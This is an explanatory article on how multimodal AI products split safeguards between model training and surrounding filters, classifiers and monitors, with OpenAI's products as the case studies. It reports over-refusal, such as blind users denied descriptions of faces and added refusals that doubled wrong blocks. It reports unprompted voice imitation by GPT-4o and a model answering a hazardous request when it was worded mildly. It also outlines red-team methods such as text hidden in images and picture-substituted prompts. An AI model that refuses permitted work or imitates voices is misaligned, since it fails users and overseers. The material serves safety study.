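# Model-level and system-level safeguards for multimodal AI products, and how to judge whether they work

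## What is built into the model and what is built around it

A multimodal AI product is a service, such as ChatGPT, that runs on a model that can take in or produce more than one kind of content: text, images, audio or video. People use these products to edit photographs, interpret documents, draw diagrams and hold spoken conversations. Some people also try to use them to make sexual images of real people, identify strangers from their faces or get help with a crime. Developers guard against this misuse in the model itself, by training it to decline harmful requests or answer only the harmless part, and around the model, by checking what users send, what the model returns and who is asking.

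A *model-level mitigation* is a change the developer makes to the model in training. A *system-level safeguard* is a check or limit that runs around the model and that the developer can alter without retraining the model. The distinction affects how quickly the developer can fix a problem. If a filter blocks too little, the developer can change its threshold the same day, but correcting unwanted behavior in the model takes more training and another round of tests.

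### One request, from upload to stored record

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a colleague and types, "Show him being led away in handcuffs." OpenAI's published accounts of several products together describe the path such a request takes.

Checks begin when a user uploads a file. In its account of how it combats child sexual exploitation, OpenAI describes hash matching, in which software reduces a file to a short fingerprint and compares it with a library of fingerprints from known abuse images. A new image has no fingerprint in the library, so OpenAI also runs a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, on uploaded content.

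OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes the next steps. A system card is a developer's report on a product's risks, safeguards and test results. Before the request goes to the image generator, a language model checks it against the usage policy, and the product refuses requests that break the policy. The chat model can also refuse by itself. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes an arrangement in which the chat model either declined to write an image prompt or expanded the user's message into a fuller one, leaving out the names of public figures.

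In Images 2.5, a separate monitor checks everything that goes into the generator, and the product analyses the photograph and prompt together to look for malicious edits. The monitor also checks the generated picture before the user sees it.

A picture that passes the checks carries two marks of its origin. C2PA metadata is an industry-standard record that travels with the file, and SynthID is an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. Audio can also carry SynthID, which OpenAI added to supported audio from its GPT-Live voice models on July 31, 2026, according to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). These marks help people work out later where a file came from, but they don't block anything.

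OpenAI can also review conversations offline. To find biological misuse, automated systems and human reviewers look for patterns across conversations, using the image monitor's findings as one of their signals. OpenAI suspends some of the accounts involved.

If the user had only asked what is written on the badge on the colleague's jacket, the request would have skipped the generator, and the output check would have applied to the chat model's text. In a voice product, the answer is speech, sometimes produced by the same model that processed the question.

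### Does it travel with the weights?

A model's weights are the numbers that training has set, stored in a file that someone can copy. If someone copied that file to a computer with none of the company's other software on it, the protections that still worked would be model-level, and those that were missing would be system-level.

On the bare computer, the chat model would still decline the handcuffs picture if training had taught it to, but there would be no upload scan, monitor or threat of account suspension. Filtering of training data happens long before refusal training, and its effect also stays with the model wherever it runs. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company removed documents that its classifiers and word lists marked as likely to contain inappropriate erotic content.

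OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes red teaming, in which testers try to make a product misbehave, with no system-level mitigations in place. The testers began with a version that had no safety training and did two more rounds as OpenAI improved it. OpenAI learned from the early testing that sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm needed attention, but that the model without safety training already followed policy on voice cloning and impersonation.

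The system prompt is harder to classify as model-level or system-level. It is a block of instructions that the developer puts before a conversation, usually out of the user's sight. It belongs at the system level because the developer can rewrite it in minutes and copying the weights does not copy the prompt. But its effect depends on how well the model has been trained to follow instructions, whereas an output filter can block a picture whatever the model does.

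OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes how the company used these options to handle music. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for copyrighted content, built filters to detect and block music in its output and, for a limited early release of the voice product, instructed the model not to sing at all. That instruction, presumably a line in the system prompt, is the crudest of these measures and probably the easiest to withdraw.

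Speed and user experience can determine which safeguard a developer chooses. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI compared ways of getting the chat model to write image prompts that describe a wider variety of people. Tuning the system prompt alone raised the score on an internal test from 60.8 to 64.0. Adding a second model to rewrite each prompt raised it to as high as 77.1. OpenAI launched with only the tuned system prompt, citing latency, performance and user experience.

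A guard model is a separate model that judges whether an input or output breaks a content policy. It is a system-level safeguard, even though it has trained weights of its own, because a model-level safeguard must be in the weights of the model being protected. A copy of the chat model does not include the guard, and retraining the guard does not change the chat model.

The guard described in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) accepts text and images. It returns an overall flag, a flag and a score for each category of harm, and the type of input that set off each flag. Another OpenAI guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, can work directly from a written policy, so training a guard is partly a matter of choice. OpenAI found, however, that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better.

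If a product uses several models, the test has to be repeated for each one. GPT-Live passes more complex work to OpenAI's other models, and those results reflect the safety training of whichever model produced them.

OpenAI was using this vocabulary before it had a widely available model that could interpret images. In 2022 it described a change that made DALL·E 2's pictures of people more diverse as one "applied at the system level". The *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023 paired "model-level changes" with "system-level mitigations". The *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* of September 2023 applied the same distinction to image inputs, with extra safety training data at the model level and software that reads and scores the text in pictures at the system level. By August 2024, when the GPT-4o card appeared, OpenAI was using the phrase "both the model- and system-levels" about speech.

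### What pictures and voices add

A harmful request can combine text and a photograph that are each harmless alone. "When is this place usually empty?" is a reasonable question about a photograph of a museum, but with a photograph of a neighbour's house it may come from someone planning a burglary. A filter that checks only the text or only the photograph would find nothing to block. When preparing GPT-4V, OpenAI treated such combinations as a new risk and added examples of them to post-training, the stage after the first large training run in which a model learns how to respond. In internal tests afterwards, the model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice.

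A filter on typed text misses words inside an image, so for GPT-4V, OpenAI extracted text from images with character-recognition software and gave it a moderation score, as it would for a typed message. With image generators, the output can be a problem even when the prompt is not. OpenAI found that innocent prompts could lead an early version of DALL·E 3 to produce pictures that its policy forbade, so checking prompts alone cannot solve the problem.

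GPT-4V refuses to identify people from photographs, state sensitive traits such as race, or draw conclusions that the picture cannot support. OpenAI reported a refusal rate above 98% for identification requests. This caution also kept useful information from blind and low-vision testers of Be My AI, a tool that describes a user's surroundings. They repeatedly asked what the people they met looked like, which a sighted person can see. As a compromise, OpenAI worked towards describing faces without naming anyone.

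The main danger with image generators is that they can produce convincing fakes. The early DALL·E 3 occasionally generated public figures whom the user had not named, so OpenAI added an output filter to catch them. For its video generator Sora 2, OpenAI initially restricted all video uploads and any image upload that showed a photorealistic person. These upload limits are entirely outside the model. They can be applied without judging the user's intent, but they also block people who want to animate a picture of themselves.

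Voice output adds the risk of impersonation. In tests of GPT-4o, OpenAI saw rare cases in which the model imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI trained the model on a small set of preset voices and added a classifier that checks the output and blocks any other voice. Training also raised the rate at which the model correctly refused to identify people by voice from 83% to 98%. The rate at which it correctly complied with acceptable requests, such as naming the source of a famous quotation, rose from 70% to 83%, so it still failed on about one in six.

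Speech also leaves very little time for checks. A product can hold back a picture until the output check has finished, but a long wait would spoil a spoken conversation. GPT-4o replied to speech in 320 milliseconds on average, about as fast as a person. Much of its checking used a text transcript, which cannot show that the voice is wrong, so the voice classifier ran on the sound itself while the model was speaking.

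Newer voice models make this harder. OpenAI explains in its account of GPT-Live's engineering that earlier systems handled each turn as a separate block of audio. GPT-Live listens and responds continuously, so there may be no finished answer to inspect. The system checks inputs and outputs during the conversation. When it detects something unsafe, it can steer the reply, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message, show sources of support in text or, in higher-risk cases, end the call. A listener may still hear the first words of an unsafe sentence before the system intervenes.

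### Counting catches and mistakes

In a hypothetical example, a model receives 100 requests for a picture. Twenty ask for something the policy forbids, and eighty are harmless. The model declines some requests, and an output check examines every picture it makes. For simplicity, we assume that every picture made from a forbidden request violates the policy and that no other picture does.

| Outcome | 20 harmful requests | 80 harmless requests |
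|---|---:|---:|
| The model declines | 10 | 5 |
| The model makes a picture and the check blocks it | 8 | 3 |
| The picture reaches the user | 2 | 72 |

The check blocks 8 of the 10 violating pictures, so its *recall*, the share of violating items that it catches, is 80%. It also blocks 3 of the 75 harmless pictures, a *false-positive rate* of 4%. It blocks 11 pictures in all, so its *precision*, the share of flagged items that violate the policy, is 8 out of 11, or 73%.

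Those figures describe the check alone. *Over-refusal*, which means refusing or blocking a request the product should have served, also includes the model's mistakes. Here it is 5 plus 3 out of 80 harmless requests, or 10%. The *end-to-end unsafe rate* is the share of all test requests for which a violating output reaches the user after every layer has acted. Here it is 2 in 100.

In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4o's voice classifier caught every meaningful departure from the preset voice (100% recall), but a few of its alarms were false (96% precision in English and 95% in other languages). A false alarm cuts off the user's conversation, and OpenAI acknowledged that this happened more often than necessary when people were not speaking English.

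Recall, the share of violating pictures that the checks catch, can mislead by itself. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 reports tests of two modes on prompts written to provoke violations. In instant mode, 22.0% of the generated pictures violated policy, and the checks caught 96.1% of those. In thinking mode, the model had learned safe completion, which means meeting the harmless part of a request and leaving out the rest. Only 6.7% of its pictures violated policy, and the checks caught 87.5% of those, perhaps because the violations that remain after such training are harder to spot. Undetected violations made up almost the same share of all generated pictures in both modes, about 0.9% in instant mode and 0.8% in thinking mode, despite the lower recall in thinking mode.

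Precision depends heavily on how rare violations are. If the invented check, with its 80% recall and 4% false-positive rate, screened 100,000 pictures from ordinary traffic where one in a thousand violates the policy, it would catch 80 of the 100 violations and wrongly block 3,996 harmless pictures. Its precision would fall from 73% to about 2%. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that OpenAI puts its output at more than 3 billion images a week, a figure that has not been independently audited. At that volume, even a check with a 0.1% false-positive rate would block about 3 million harmless pictures a week.

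## Deciding which layer should handle which harm

Before choosing safeguards, a developer has to work out what people will do with the model. The developer can predict some harms from earlier products, but others appear only when people outside the company start using the model. OpenAI's accounts of GPT-4V and GPT-4o show how the company listed the harms an unreleased model could cause and chose a safeguard against each.

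### Finding the harms

OpenAI finished training GPT-4V in 2022 and began giving outsiders access in March 2023. One was the organisation Be My Eyes. Nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested its tool, Be My AI, until early August. By September the group had grown to 16,000 people, who requested an average of 25,000 descriptions a day.

The testers reported errors, invented details, and limits that came from the product's design and policies. One said the model had "very confidently" described an item that was not on the menu. A content filter would not catch that, because a false sentence about a menu doesn't break any policy. Be My Eyes dealt with the problem outside the software by telling people not to rely on the tool to read prescriptions, check ingredients for allergens or cross the street, and by letting them switch to a human volunteer at any time.

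OpenAI also gave more than a thousand alpha testers access over three months and studied samples of their traffic from July and August. It looked for attempts to identify people, get medical advice or solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs. A fifth of the sampled prompts asked for a general description or explanation, with questions such as "who is this?" When OpenAI broke the requests down further, it found questions about diagnoses, treatments and medication, along with several kinds of privacy risk. It used these findings to refine its tests, the model and the surrounding system.

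Ordinary testers show how people commonly use a model, while red teamers look for what could go wrong. Medically trained red teamers found that GPT-4V could confuse left and right on a scan, and OpenAI concluded that the model was not fit for any medical function. Other red teamers found that it gave the historical meaning of the Templar Cross but not its modern use by American hate groups. OpenAI added refusals for some, but not all, obviously harmful answers about hate groups.

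For GPT-4o, OpenAI recruited more than 100 external red teamers from 29 countries who together spoke 45 languages. They worked in four phases from early March to late June 2024. In the first phase, 10 people tested an early version of the model with single exchanges of speech and text. In the second, 30 people tested a version with some safety measures that accepted images and could hold longer conversations. In the third, 65 people tested improved safeguards and a version that could also produce images. The fourth phase, also with 65 people, was the only one to use the full iPhone app, with live conversations and video.

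The order probably affects which safeguards are possible. Developers can still change the model's training to address a problem that testers find in March, but if a problem turns up in the app in late June, they may only have time to add a filter or a new instruction. OpenAI doesn't say whether this happened with GPT-4o.

OpenAI turned the red teamers' conversations into repeatable tests, scored by software or by people. It also converted existing written tests into speech with Voice Engine, its text-to-speech system. OpenAI acknowledged that synthetic speech might not represent background noise, tone of voice or people talking over each other. The converted tests might therefore miss some failures, because OpenAI also saw anecdotal evidence that noise, echoes and interruptions weakened the model's safety behaviour.

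By 2026, OpenAI could also learn from an earlier voice product. For GPT-Live, it built tests from recordings that users had agreed to share, choosing cases that the existing voice models did not yet handle well. Such tests are good for finding known weaknesses, but they can't reveal harms that come only from something the new model does for the first time.

### How OpenAI divided the work for GPT-4o

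OpenAI published a list of six risks that speech introduced or changed, with the measures it took against each. The table below sorts those measures by layer.

| Risk | Training | Filters and other system-level measures |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking in an unauthorised voice | Preset voices used as the model answers | Classifier that checks the voice in the output |
| Identifying a speaker by voice | Refuse, but still name the source of a famous quotation | None listed |
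| Producing copyrighted content | Refuse | Text filters adapted for speech, filters for music, and an instruction not to sing in the early release |
| Drawing conclusions about a speaker | Refuse baseless guesses and hedge plausible ones | None listed |
| Saying disallowed things aloud | None listed | Classifier on transcripts of the request and the answer |
| Erotic or violent speech | None listed | Classifier on a transcript of the request |

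OpenAI therefore used both layers for voices and copyright, training alone for identifying speakers and drawing conclusions about them, and filters alone for the last two risks. However, the entry for disallowed speech omits a model-level safeguard. Elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI explains that refusals it had trained into the model for text carried over to speech. The entry didn't need to list new training because the existing training still worked.

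The row on conclusions about a speaker covers two different behaviours. The model should refuse when asked how intelligent a speaker is, because a voice can't reveal that, but when asked about an accent, it can say that the person sounds British. A filter that blocked all comments about speakers would block the useful answer along with the baseless one.

Some harms had no settled safeguard. Red teamers got GPT-4o to repeat false information and produce conspiracy theories, and they worried that an emotional voice would make these more persuasive. OpenAI described its measures against such problems as nascent or still in development, and in the meantime it relied partly on enforcing usage policies that forbid deception.

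### Reasons for choosing a layer

OpenAI explains some of its choices. Other reasons in this table are inferences from the safeguards it picked.

| Question | A "yes" favours | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Does the judgement depend on the conversation? | Training | Inferred |
| Does the output alone show the violation? | An output check | Inferred |
| Could one failure do serious harm? | A block, often on top of training | Stated for some speech |
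| Might the rule change soon? | A system-level safeguard | Inferred |
| Would a wrong block cost the user much? | Training the model to give a partial answer | Partly stated |
| Is there little time for a check? | Training, or a check that runs during the answer | Stated for voice |
| Will the developer publish the weights? | Training | Inferred |

The usual argument for handling a harm through training is that the harm depends on context. OpenAI does most of its safety work after pre-training, the first large training run, because filtering the data alone can't address harms that depend on nuance and context. The same argument seems to apply to a filter that sees one message at a time, although OpenAI makes it only about training data. This argument has also weakened as guard models have improved. For example, OpenAI's monitor in ChatGPT Images 2.5 is a reasoning model trained to consider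 the intent behind a prompt.

An output check works best when the violation is visible in the output. Suppose a chat model replies, "That is Maria Lopez." It may have recognised her face, which the policy forbids, or read her name badge, which is fine. The sentence is the same either way, so a filter that receives only the text can't distinguish the two cases.

The severity of a harm can justify a rule that also blocks some harmless requests. OpenAI restricted erotic and violent speech because hearing such material may be more evocative or harmful than reading it. Its filter checks only a transcript of the user's request, so it can run before the model speaks. It may also stop someone who wants to hear a violent passage from a novel, a tradeoff OpenAI apparently accepted.

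The severity of a failure also depends on what the model can do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but describes safeguards adapted to each model's abilities. A developer can also leave out the ability that would make a harm possible. OpenAI launched GPT-Live without the ability to run code and with little access to tools of its own, and said it would reassess its cybersecurity safeguards before expanding these abilities.

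A rule that may soon change is easier to manage outside the model. For example, the instruction not to sing applied only to a limited early release of GPT-4o's voice mode. But OpenAI trained GPT-4V to refuse to draw conclusions about people, even though it described these refusals as conservative and hoped to relax them. It may have judged that a filter could not make the distinctions it wanted.

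Concern about blocking acceptable requests has also affected policy. When OpenAI launched a new image generator in ChatGPT in March 2025, its head of model behaviour wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that the company was moving from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a more precise approach aimed at real-world harm. This explains why OpenAI wanted narrower rules, but not which layer should enforce them.

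OpenAI built safeguards that act while GPT-Live is speaking, and says it did so because voice conversation moves quickly. It protects teenagers at both the model and system levels. It trained the model to behave age-appropriately, which the model needs to do throughout a conversation, and gave parents a setting that controls whether their teenager can use voice at all.

Publishing the weights removes most of these choices. The safeguards trained into the model are then the only ones certain to be there at the start, and retraining may remove them.

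### Imitating the user's voice

During testing, GPT-4o imitated a user's voice without being asked, so training it to refuse impersonation requests would not have solved the problem.

Speaking in an unapproved voice is an easy violation to define because the product allows only a few voices. A classifier can compare the model's speech with those voices while the model is talking, without knowing what the conversation is about.

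Failing to block an imitation could do serious harm, and OpenAI was concerned that people might use imitation for fraud or to spread false information. A wrong block ends a conversation, which is annoying but usually much less harmful. This favours an output check that errs on the side of stopping, even if it causes the false alarms that OpenAI reported.

Training on the preset voices makes imitation less likely, so the classifier has less to catch. OpenAI still wanted the classifier because the trained model could imitate a voice by accident.

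GPT-Live raised the question of whether the second layer was still necessary, because early red teaming found that the model followed the policy on voice cloning even before safety training. OpenAI still kept the preset voices and added safeguards against imitating real people. Given the possible harm, it makes sense not to rely on good behaviour that nobody deliberately trained.

The list of approved voices can differ between products. OpenAI offers businesses a wider selection and tells those that want a custom voice to ask its sales team about eligibility (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT-Live-1 in the API*, 2026). That adds a check on who the customer is, which training the model could not provide.

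### Naming a stranger

Identifying people needs more judgement. In OpenAI's example, if an unknown person recites "four score and seven years ago", GPT-4o should attribute the words to Abraham Lincoln. If a celebrity says an ordinary sentence, GPT-4o should refuse to say who is speaking unless the recording itself names them.

A filter that searches the answer for names would get many of these cases wrong. The model has both the recording and the question, so it can better distinguish a quotation from an attempt to identify someone. This is probably why OpenAI relied on training alone, though the reason it gives is that identification threatens privacy, especially for private individuals, and could aid surveillance.

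Photographs also raised a legal concern. According to Deccan Herald's *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces*, Illinois and Europe require companies to get consent before using people's biometric information, including a record of a face's shape. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, told the reporter that the model could recognise mainly public figures. It might also invent a name for someone who was almost famous, so both correct and wrong identifications were risks.

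OpenAI trained GPT-4V to refuse to name people or say whether two photographs show the same person. Microsoft also had access to the technology, but its Bing chatbot showed some users who uploaded images a message that a "privacy blur" had hidden the faces. A blur doesn't depend on the model refusing correctly, and it works however the user phrases the question. But it also hides everything else a face might show, including whether the person is smiling.

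The choice can still depend on which company provides the model. *Face-Human-Bench* (2025), a test of how well models understand faces and people, compared GPT-4V and GPT-4o through OpenAI's API and Microsoft's Azure service. Both models did much worse on Azure at estimating age and recognising expressions. One reply described the image as too blurry, which would fit a blur applied before it reached the model, but the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

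Strict rules on identity also block harmless uses. *MMPB* (2025), which tests whether models can adapt to a particular user, describes cases in which someone provides a labelled photograph of a person and asks whether the same person appears in another picture. Models sometimes answered "Unknown". *MMPB* attributes this to safety training and filters in models such as GPT-4V, Claude and Gemini, and says developers are cautious because of laws such as the EU AI Act. This explanation comes from outside the companies, and the paper acknowledges that a difference in angle or lighting may sometimes leave a model unsure. The explanation is, however, consistent with OpenAI's rule against comparing two people's photographs.

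### When blind users lost descriptions of faces

A broad rule can deprive users of information they want, as one did in the app Be My AI. Jonathan Mosen, a blind businessman in New Zealand who tested the app in 2023, could use it to tell the shampoo from the shower gel in a hotel bathroom. Deccan Herald reported that the app then stopped telling him about people's faces and said they had been obscured for privacy reasons. Mosen thought he should have the same information as a sighted person.

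Other users were angry too. David Redmond wrote that week about heated arguments in Facebook groups, where some people blamed Be My Eyes. But the organisation was using OpenAI's model and could not simply restore the missing descriptions itself.

In *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023), Be My Eyes said it wanted basic descriptions, not the power to identify anyone. Without such descriptions, blind people found it hard to check their own appearance or enjoy family photographs and social media. Be My Eyes agreed there were legitimate privacy concerns, and warned that the app might refuse some pictures while the companies looked for a solution.

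Blurring is a poor way to enforce that distinction because it can only stop the model from recognising a face by also stopping it from describing one. A trained model can mention a beard and a smile and leave out the name, so the compromise OpenAI was working towards made more sense for these users. But the model still has the information it needs to identify someone, so privacy depends on training that may fail.

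OpenAI could instead have made an exception for blind people, but it left open whether they should receive special consideration and whether its models should identify public figures such as Alan Turing. An exception for blind people would probably have to be a system-level measure, because the same model serves everyone and something outside it must establish who qualifies. It would also require blind people to disclose their disability to get information that others can see for themselves.

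Blind people have since gained access to descriptions of their own appearance, which has created different problems. *Blind users can use AI models as virtual mirrors* describes a man who found that a model's account of his hair colour and expressions didn't match his own understanding. He said this could make a person feel insecure. Psychologists worry about the effect of such judgements on people who can't check them.

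Follow-up conversations may be a greater difficulty for multimodal models than accurate first descriptions. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026) analyses 551 diary entries by blind and low-vision people. The models' descriptions of participants' photographs averaged 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy, but the models struggled more in the conversations that followed, which participants started in 68% of entries. The paper proposes nine behaviours for safer guidance and considers how model trainers, app developers and users can each encourage them. It recommends that trainers use examples of successful conversations between blind people and human assistants. A filter could block a bad answer, but it couldn't teach a model to give that kind of help.

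### Harmful writing inside an image

When a harmful request arrives as a photograph or screenshot of text, a system-level check is an obvious choice, because it can extract the words and send them to the filter that already handles typed messages. The check can finish before the model answers, and the developer can update it whenever the text filter changes.

The words in an upload don't by themselves show what the user wants. A person might upload a threatening letter to ask for a translation, or a page of extremist propaganda to ask who wrote it. A filter that checks only the extracted words could block both. The model can use the uploaded text and the question together, which is a reason to train it as well as use a filter.

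OpenAI used both layers for GPT-4V. OpenAI noted that methods for finding jailbreaks in text don't work when the text is inside an image, so it had to rely on the model's ability to interpret images. It also ran the words extracted from images through its moderation system. On screenshots of requests that the model should refuse, the two layers together met OpenAI's internal target of a 100% refusal rate.

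That result is encouraging but narrow, because OpenAI made the screenshots from text it already had. The test showed whether known requests got through as images, not whether people could find new ones. GPT-4V also sometimes missed text and characters in images, so it could fail to recognize a request it should refuse.

Text extraction also can't help with harmful images that contain no words. When red teamers showed GPT-4V the symbols of lesser-known hate groups, it sometimes praised them. Either the model or an image classifier has to recognise such symbols. Training can teach the model the different meanings of a cross, but the symbols in use keep changing, and a separate classifier would be easier to update.

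### Comparing one layer with two

Outside research gives some support for adding other safeguards to training. *SoK* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 229 works on the safety and security of multimodal models and tested 15 defences. Defences within the model were at most 51.8% accurate on altered inputs in one class of attack, called co-modality misleading attacks. They also did poorly against attacks that corrupt what a model learns. System-level filters showed "stronger potential", and *SoK* concluded that defences in the model alone were insufficient.

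Accuracy on altered inputs measures whether a model still gets the right answer, not whether it refuses a harmful request. Sun and colleagues also cover a much wider range of models, including some that only match pictures with text, so their study doesn't directly compare the safeguards in a commercial chatbot. Their findings are a good reason not to rely on the model alone, but a developer can't use them to work out how many harmful pictures a particular filter would stop.

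OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers image generation in ChatGPT, comes closer to answering that question. OpenAI reran thousands of red teamers' conversations with and without refusals by the chat model. With prompt and output blocking alone, the product avoided unsafe output in 95.5% of cases. Adding the chat model's refusals raised that to 97.1%, but the share of acceptable requests it served fell from 94.1% to 85.6%. The failure rate for unsafe output therefore fell by about a third, while over-refusal more than doubled. The red teamers were trying to defeat the safeguards, so ordinary users may have met fewer wrong refusals.

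## Training the model to refuse or to answer safely

Training produced the refusals that made ChatGPT's image generation safer but also blocked some acceptable requests. A developer can influence this behaviour by choosing the data for the model's initial training, showing it examples of good behaviour afterwards, and teaching it to work through a written policy before it answers.

### Filtering the training data

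Before training GPT-4o, OpenAI used its moderation tools and safety classifiers to remove from the training data material that could contribute to harm, including child sexual abuse material, hateful and violent content, and information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It also filtered explicit images out of the data for image generation and reduced the amount of personal information. It fingerprinted images that people had asked it not to train on and removed every match.

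Filtering training data works best when the harmful content consists of specific items that the developer can delete. An image generator that has seen very little pornography should be worse at producing it, however a user words the request. Dangerous knowledge about weapons is harder to filter out, because some of it follows from ordinary chemistry and biology that the developer wants to keep. Filtering can do almost nothing about harm that comes from combining harmless content, such as a photograph of a knife and a photograph of a crowd, because a useful model needs to recognise both.

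Filtering training data may make a model worse at recognising what it should avoid. For example, a model that has learned little about hate groups is probably more likely to praise their symbols, as GPT-4V sometimes did. OpenAI describes filtering as an additional layer of defence, but it didn't publish a measurement of the effect of GPT-4o's filters.

### How GPT-4V learned to refuse

GPT-4V first learned to predict the next word in a large collection of text and images. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between answers guide further training. The model kept the refusals it had learned for text, and it refused as reliably on written requests as the language model it was built on.

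OpenAI had plenty of harmful text prompts but needed examples in which the harm was split between words and pictures. It made them from the prompts it already had:

1. GPT-4 picked out the two most harmful short phrases in each text prompt.
2. OpenAI replaced each phrase with a picture from the web. In its example, the prompt asks how to kill people, with a photograph of a knife in place of the verb and a photograph of people in place of the noun.
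3. Human reviewers checked that the meaning had survived and threw out poor examples.
4. OpenAI paired the examples with a variety of system messages, so that the refusal would not depend on one set of instructions, and added them to post-training.

This was an easy way to reuse existing work, but it produced something like a rebus, in which each picture stands for a word. Few people write to a chatbot that way. When someone sends a photograph of a real place with an innocent-looking question, the question is a complete sentence without the photograph, and the model has to work out what the two mean together.

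OpenAI used a different source of training data for ungrounded inferences, which are conclusions about a person that the picture can't support. Red teamers had already written many requests for such inferences, and people reviewed them before OpenAI trained on them. When given a photograph of someone and asked "What is this person's personality type?", the model was supposed to apologise in one line and decline.

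After this training, GPT-4V refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice and 100% of requests for ungrounded inferences in OpenAI's internal tests. It did much worse on refusal style, where OpenAI counted only concise refusals as correct. That score rose from 44.4% to 72.2% for illicit advice and from 7.5% to 50% for ungrounded inferences.

The high refusal rates warrant some caution. OpenAI also used picture substitution to turn GPT-4's text tests on self-harm, sexual material and violence into image tests. If it built the illicit advice test the same way, the model was tested on puzzles much like those it trained on. Refusal rates also don't measure how many harmless requests the model refused.

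### What GPT-4o learned to do with voices

Speech required finer distinctions, such as refusing to name a speaker but still recognising a famous quotation. OpenAI compared an early version of GPT-4o with the one it released:

| Behaviour | Early version | Released version |
|---|---:|---:|
| Refuses to identify a speaker when it should | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Answers a question about a speaker when it should | 0.70 | 0.83 |
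| Responds correctly to questions about a speaker's traits | 0.60 | 0.84 |

Both scores for identifying speakers went up. Training the model to refuse more often would have raised the first and lowered the second, so the model seems to have learned the distinction, although imperfectly. The score for traits is harder to interpret because it combines refusing baseless guesses with answering plausible questions, and the 16% of responses that were still wrong could be errors of either kind.

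OpenAI also measured how well the refusals GPT-4o learned in text carried over to speech, by scoring transcripts of its spoken answers. The model avoided unsafe answers in 95% of text tests and 93% of audio tests. It avoided refusing harmless requests in 81% of text tests and 82% of audio tests. In a fuller set of tests, it avoided unsafe answers 99% of the time in text and 100% of the time, after rounding, in audio.

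OpenAI also trained the model on a range of voices so that its safeguards would work across accents. It tested safety behaviour with three of its own voices and 27 recorded English voices from many countries, and found no difference between them. The speech was again synthetic, so the result may not hold in a noisy room.

The close match between text and audio may arise because a single neural network handles both. *The Alignment Curse* (2026) shows mathematically that if a model represents the spoken and written versions of a request in nearly the same way internally, its rates of unsafe output for the two must also be close, so weaknesses carry over along with refusals.

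### Teaching the model to reason about policy

OpenAI trained its reasoning models o1 and o3 with deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model the text of a rule so that it doesn't have to infer the rule from examples alone. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. The developer attaches the relevant policy to a prompt and tells a reasoning model to consult it before answering. Another model, also given the policy, discards unsafe answers. The developer then trains a new model on the original prompt without the policy, using the recorded reasoning and answer as the target. The new model learns to recall and apply the policy without being given the text. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for making the right decision.

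Reasoning helps a model apply a clear rule to an unusual case, but it doesn't help much if the rule tests for the wrong thing. Yuan and colleagues asked o3 for technical details about setting off pyrotechnic material from a distance, and it answered in full. When they asked for the same details in slightly blunter words, it refused. Its answer depended more on whether the user sounded malicious than on what the information could be used to do.

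Images make it harder to judge whether a request is safe, because they can hide a real risk or make a harmless request look dangerous. To reduce harmful answers and needless refusals, *SafeCoT* (2025) trains vision-language models, which take in text and images, to reason briefly about both together before they answer.

### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI's next approach, safe completions, was to focus more on whether the answer is safe and less on guessing the user's intent. A model trained this way still answers harmless requests in full, but gives only general guidance where the details are restricted. If it can't safely help at all, it declines, explains why and suggests an alternative.

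This also required OpenAI to change its policy on wrongdoing, which now restricts answers based on whether they would meaningfully help someone cause harm, rather than whether the user was seeking instructions. For example, a model can now give an overview of how car thieves commonly work, but not detailed guidance. It should still refuse someone who states a clear intention to hurt people, even if the information would otherwise be acceptable.

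The reinforcement learning gives each answer a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and multiplies them:

*r = h × s*

As a hypothetical example, a detailed, dangerous answer might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward would be 0. A bare refusal might score 1 for safety but only 0.1 for helpfulness, so its reward would be 0.1. A safe overview that scores 0.6 for helpfulness would get a reward of 0.6, so the model learns to give that kind of answer.

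Multiplying helpfulness by safety could, however, push the model towards minor violations if they make an answer much more useful, because OpenAI gives borderline violations an intermediate safety score. An answer with a helpfulness of 0.9 and a safety of 0.8 would earn 0.72, more than the safe overview.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model resembling o4-mini that were meant to differ only in their safety training. They also compared the released models o3, which OpenAI had trained to refuse, and GPT-5 Thinking, which it had trained on safe completions. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with four answers to each.

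In the controlled comparison, safe completion improved safety on dual-use requests, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Safety on malicious requests stayed about the same overall but fell slightly on those about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues thought these extra failures were probably less serious, which would fit a reward that tolerates minor violations. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 points on malicious ones, but the two models also differed in data, design and general ability.

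When the newer models did fail, their answers tended to be less harmful. On 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, a grading model rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. These percentages cover only the unsafe answers, so they don't measure how often each model failed.

Outside reviewers, who had not seen OpenAI's policy, then compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour:

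| Comparison | Training | Share rated safe | Share judged more helpful |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Controlled pair | Refusal | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Controlled pair | Safe completion | 0.90 | 0.53 |
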